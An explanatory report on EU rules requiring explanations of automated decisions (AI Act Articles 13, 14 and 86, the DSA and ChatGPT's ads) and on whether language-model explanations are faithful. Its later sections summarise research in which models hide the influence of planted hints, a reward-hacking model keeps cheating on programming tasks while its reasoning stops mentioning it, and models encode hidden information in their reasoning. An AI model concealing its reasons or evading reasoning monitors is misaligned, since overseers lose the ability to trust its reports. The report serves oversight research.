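EU law requires explanations of automated systems other than ad targeting. The AI Act, for example, requires them for uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness. Many newer systems contain language models, which can write explanations of their own outputs. Companies and regulators hope to use these explanations to supervise the systems, so it matters whether the explanations are any more faithful than ad notices.

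### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that buys credit-scoring software is a deployer. Three of the Act's articles directly concern explanations. The dates below apply to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring.

| Provision | Who owes the duty, and to whom | What it requires | Applies from |
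|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider, to the deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | Provider, for the people who oversee the system | A design that lets them understand its limits, notice anomalies and avoid over-relying on it | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Deployer, to the person affected | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 (disputed) |

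Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles apply to AI in regulated products from August 2028.

The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so Mahale (2026) argues in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that people have had the right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead ties the right's practical reach to the timetable for high-risk systems. Two other changes in the amendment support the later date. The amendment postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and it revised Article 111 so that the Act covers older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly. On a literal reading, a bank that started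 using its scoring software before December 2027 would owe no explanation under Article 86 until someone redesigned the software.

In the meantime, people may have a right to an explanation under the GDPR. CK, the woman refused a phone contract in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, relied on that right because the decision about her was fully automated. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right (Article 86(3)), and AlgoSoc argues that this may limit its practical effect. Article 86 adds most when a human makes the decision based on a system's output.

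### "Main elements" and "main parameters"

*Article 86*, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's "main elements". Mahale points out that neither requirement expressly covers how the system produced its output. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who scores below 500, and an applicant scores 480. The bank could truthfully explain that its software gave a score of 480 and that a loan officer applied the limit, but the applicant would still not know why the score was 480.

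This resembles an ad notice that accurately reports the advertiser's criteria but omits delivery. A court might not accept it, because the explanation also has to be "meaningful". *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned in much the same way in the CK case. If the score determines nearly every outcome, the reasons for the score are arguably among the main elements of the decision.

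Even a faithful list of factors might not be enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2017 paper by Edwards and Veale for the point that a correct attribution has little meaning for people who can't use it to challenge the decision or fix an error. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that courts should read the word "explanation" broadly. But under a broad reading, a bank could justify a refusal by pointing to the applicant's large debts. That justification could be legally sound without revealing that the model had relied on the applicant's postcode, which an inspector looking for discrimination needs to know.

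Annex III also covers systems that place targeted job ads, so both the AI Act and the DSA may apply to them. Yet Article 86 would help little against the skewed delivery that researchers found in job ads on Facebook. A woman who never sees an ad for a lumber job does not know to ask for an explanation, and she might struggle to show that not seeing it was a "decision" that significantly affected her.

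### Saying what an explanation supports

Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause this bias. A convincing explanation could make the bias worse, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge who trusts a forecast because it comes with a reason.

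*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers state what a reader may conclude from an explanation. In its example, a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account learns that she would get a loan if she had $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that having more than $14,000 would not count against her. With a complex model, both assumptions might be false even though the explanation was true.

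Their card for a small decision tree, trained on German credit data, adds the missing conditions. It advises the applicant to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice holds for any larger sum as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, that housing makes no difference, and that a change of job might alter the result. The provider has to establish these facts about the model before printing them. That is feasible for a decision tree, whose rules anyone can read. For a large model, the provider might only be able to state that the advice holds for exactly these inputs, which would at least warn the applicant not to spend two years acting on it.

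### Tracing a decision through an agent

An AI *agent* reaches a decision through a series of steps, such as looking up a record, calling another program and writing a conclusion. Mahale shows with a constructed example that even someone who can rerun the agent may blame the wrong step.

The example has four steps, each with a result of 0 or 1. Only the lookup and the final step matter, and the final step copies the lookup's result nine times in ten. The outcome is the average of these two results. In the run being explained, both are 1, so the outcome is 1. Mahale picks one step at a time and reruns it and every later step. Rerunning from the lookup lowers the expected outcome by 0.5. Rerunning from an irrelevant step before the lookup also lowers it by 0.5, because the lookup is rerun too.

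Reusing the original run's random numbers for the later steps corrects this error, and the irrelevant step's effect falls to zero. But in about one run in ten, the lookup's effect is also exactly zero, because its direct influence and its influence through the final step cancel out. A zero therefore does not prove that a step was irrelevant. Mahale also compared two reasonable rules for identifying the responsible step. One selects the last step that still affected the outcome, and the other selects the step with the largest effect. The two rules gave different answers in 52 of 60 runs.

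An investigator needs a detailed record of the run to make any of these calculations. According to Mahale, the Act sets minimum contents for automatic logs only for remote biometric identification, so a provider of credit-scoring software largely decides how much detail to keep. Companies must keep the technical documentation for ten years but the logs for only six months at minimum. If an applicant complains after a year, the company might already have deleted the logs of what the agent did, even though it still has a full description of how the agent was meant to work.

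### Hints that models leave out

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have tested whether it is by adding something to influence the answer and checking whether the text mentions it. The researchers who bought Facebook ads to check the notices used the same logic.

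*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, the researchers gave the models worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Across 13 kinds of task, planted biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers checked 426 explanations that supported biased answers and found one that mentioned the bias.

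Anthropic applied the same idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. In another experiment, models trained with rewards for exploiting such hints mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

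*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Young asked each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training type and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. Models acknowledged a user's suggested answer 53.9 per cent of the time, but acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5 per cent of the time.

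These results show that low rates are not inevitable, but the exact figures are uncertain. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The models also date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that answers summarise the reasoning and leave most of it out. The 87.5 per cent figure is also close to the best model's rate on the main measure, so the keyword search probably counted some texts that mentioned a hint without acknowledging its effect. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the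 hint.

### How much silence proves

The acknowledgement rate determines what an overseer can conclude when the reasoning does not mention a factor. Suppose a forbidden factor, such as nationality, affects 10 per cent of a system's decisions, and the reasoning mentions it only when it affected the decision. An overseer reads the reasoning for one decision and finds no mention of nationality.

| How often the reasoning acknowledges the factor | Chance that it affected this decision anyway | Chance of at least one mention in 20 affected decisions |
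|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | Almost 100% |
| 25% | 7.7% | 99.7% |
| 2% | 9.8% | 33% |

If the reasoning mentions a factor in 25 per cent of the decisions it affected, one text that omits the factor lowers the probability that it played a part only from 10 to 7.7 per cent, which is almost worthless to the applicant. But an overseer who reads the texts for 20 affected decisions would very probably find at least one mention, provided that the omissions are independent of one another. The same reasoning can therefore help to find a general problem even when it is useless as an explanation to one person. At the 2 per cent rate seen after training that rewarded exploiting hints, even 20 texts would probably contain no mention.

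### A wrong account of a right sum

Hints come from outside the model, but a model's explanation can also be compared with its internal computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They used a simplified copy of the network to trace which internal features contributed to the answer, then tested some of what they found by changing those features in the original network.

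Researchers found that a model used two parallel paths to add two numbers. One path estimated the sum, and the other worked out that it ended in 5 because the numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together, the paths gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

The explanation describes a correct way to do the sum but not the way the model did it, because the model's computation did not carry a 1. Nobody had a motive to mislead. The model had learned from human writing how people explain sums, and had separately learned how to produce the answers. A user has no way to notice the error, since the method described does give 95. The example is small, and the researchers' tracing method simplifies the network and misses part of what happens. Still, the example shows that a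 model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the process it describes.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) also tested whether a model can detect anything about its own internal state. Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Since nothing in the conversation mentioned the concept, the correct reports must have depended on the internal change. But because the model missed the concept about 80 per cent of the time, its reports cannot support a claim that nothing else influenced it.

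Training may improve such reports. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features represent and how parts of the input affect their output. The training answers came from existing interpretability methods and from experiments on the models. The models learned to explain themselves better than other models could explain them, even when the other models were more capable. One of the tasks, predicting how removing part of the input would change the output, is close to what an ad notice needs. But the approach inherits the problems of the methods that supply the training answers, so if those methods credit the wrong input, the model learns to repeat the error fluently.

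### Ads inside chat assistants

A chat assistant that carries ads combines an ad auction with a language model that can talk about the ads. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, describe the main systems as of May 2026 from the companies' own documents:

| Assistant | How the company chooses and places ads | What it tells users |
|---|---|---|
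| ChatGPT | Auction weighted by relevance to the conversation; past chats and ad interactions may also count; ads appear below the answer | Ads carry a label and do not influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Uses the whole conversation in a session; ads appear below the answer | An "ad voice" explains how the ad connects to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Existing ad auctions and signals; ads appear above, below or, in some markets, within the overview | Ads carry a label |
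| Claude | No ads | Advertisers do not influence answers |

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Claims that a system did not use something are the kind an inspector can test most directly. In this case, the inspector could run the same conversations with the ad system on and off and compare the answers.

Explaining the choice of ad is harder. Suppose someone asks an assistant about knee pain after jogging and sees the running-shoe shop's ad below the reply. "This ad relates to your question about jogging" probably describes the topic correctly, but a discussion of marathons two weeks earlier may have mattered more, and an insurer may have lost the auction by a few cents. If the user then asks why the ad appeared, the assistant may have no access to the auction's records. It could still write a fluent answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the 1.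 The company could avoid this by having the assistant quote the auction's log or reply that it does not know.

ChatGPT began showing ads in 31 European markets in August 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOSE*). On 31 August, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the DSA. It has four months, until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). These include assessing and reducing risks, undergoing annual independent audits, giving researchers access to data, and maintaining a public ad repository.

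The designation does not seem to require an ad notice. Rijo explains that Article 26 applies to online platforms, and that the DSA does not count a search engine as one. ChatGPT would therefore have to state the main parameters in a public repository, but would not have to show them to the user beside the ad. On the same reading, the DSA's bans on targeting ads by profiling minors or by profiling with sensitive data would not apply either, because they are in the same group of articles. The GDPR would still restrict the use of health data from a conversation about knee pain.

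The repository may also reveal little about ads matched to conversations. Article 39 requires entries to state whether the advertiser meant to reach particular groups, and entries may not contain personal data. An entry for the shoe ad could accurately report that the shop targeted no group, even though the assistant had picked the viewers by reading their messages. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The duties may therefore not cover ads below answers that ChatGPT gave without searching the web.

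Separate ad blocks may be the easiest case. Qiu and Mei report experiments in which users often failed to notice ads woven into a chatbot's answer, though they found no company that had documented selling such placements. They define commercial influence as the change in the probability that the system recommends a product:

$$\text{influence} = P(\text{product} \mid \text{with the intervention}) - P(\text{product} \mid \text{without it})$$

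If an assistant recommends the shop's shoes in 30 of 100 runs with a sponsor's instruction and in 12 of 100 without it, the instruction raised the recommendation rate by 18 percentage points. Like the ad experiments that withhold one kind of data, this test does not rely on the model's explanation of its output, but it cannot show why the assistant made a particular recommendation.

### What carries over from ad notices

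Evidence on both ads and language models shows that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Language models make the problem worse because they write convincing, specific text about almost anything. They can generate a new reason for every case, unlike a notice limited to a short list of stock reasons.

An AI model's written reasoning can also leave out factors that influenced its answer, even when it runs to several pages. Anthropic found that reasoning which omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning which acknowledged it.

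The company also controls the form of the explanation in both cases. It can show the full reasoning, a summary or only the answer, and can train the model to write in a certain way. It has the same motives as the ad platforms described earlier, and training can serve those motives even when the company doesn't intend it to. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

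The platform writes an ad notice after the auction, so deleting the notice would not change who saw the ad. A reasoning model, however, reads its own earlier steps as it writes the next ones, so the text can be part of the computation. If a problem requires ten intermediate results and the model cannot hold them all internally, it has to write some of them down. To test whether the answer depends on the written steps, researchers can cut them short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. Young summarises work by Lanham and others that did this with Claude models and found that the effect varied greatly between tasks. Reasoning about a hard calculation may therefore be better evidence of how the model reached its answer than reasoning about an easy choice, such as whether to take a professor's suggestion.

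A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still hide information. Young cites Roger and Greenblatt, who showed that models can encode information in ordinary-looking reasoning without a human reader noticing.

Developers can also intervene on a model's internals, as Anthropic did with the sum. Outsiders cannot do this with ad models, but they can with language models whose weights anyone can download. They cannot do it with the strongest commercial models, whose developers keep the weights secret.

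### Using explanations as evidence

The best argument for reading a model's explanations is that even incomplete ones can help overseers. Baker and colleagues found that a monitor that read the reasoning caught more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions. An explicit plan to cheat is informative whenever it appears, and overseers can read it without any knowledge of the network. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If that pattern held elsewhere, reasoning would be most informative where overseers need it most, but one model's behaviour on puzzles is weak evidence that it would.

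Explanations can also suggest what to test. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan files, and the model attributes a refusal to low income. The bank can raise the income in the file and run it again. Because the model's answers vary, it should run each version many times:

| Version of the file (invented) | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 80 |
| Higher income | 78 |
| Different postcode | 35 |

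The bank discovered that the explanation was wrong without examining the network's internals. But someone had to think of changing the postcode, which the explanation did not suggest. An overseer who tests only the factors a model names will catch any it falsely claims to have used, but will miss those it used and left out.

The case against relying on explanations is strongest when they are used to approve deployment. If a company may deploy a system because its reasoning looks harmless, the company has a reason to train for harmless-looking reasoning, and the cheating experiment shows how that can go wrong. A more capable model might also learn to recognise what overseers look for. An explanation that reveals no problem is then weaker evidence of safety as the stakes rise. Overseers cannot measure how much weaker, because the tests with planted hints cover only causes that someone thought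 to plant.

For this reason, a regulator should put more weight on evidence that the explanation cannot influence, such as logs, reruns with changed inputs and tests on the network itself. The amended AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office some of the necessary powers over the systems it supervises, including AI systems that are themselves very large search engines. The Office can order a company to explain a system and provide access to it, require the company to keep relevant data, and fine it for incorrect or misleading replies. Oversight of such search engines, however, starts with the DSA's risk assessments and audits. The first round of these audits often checked whether a control existed without measuring what the model did.
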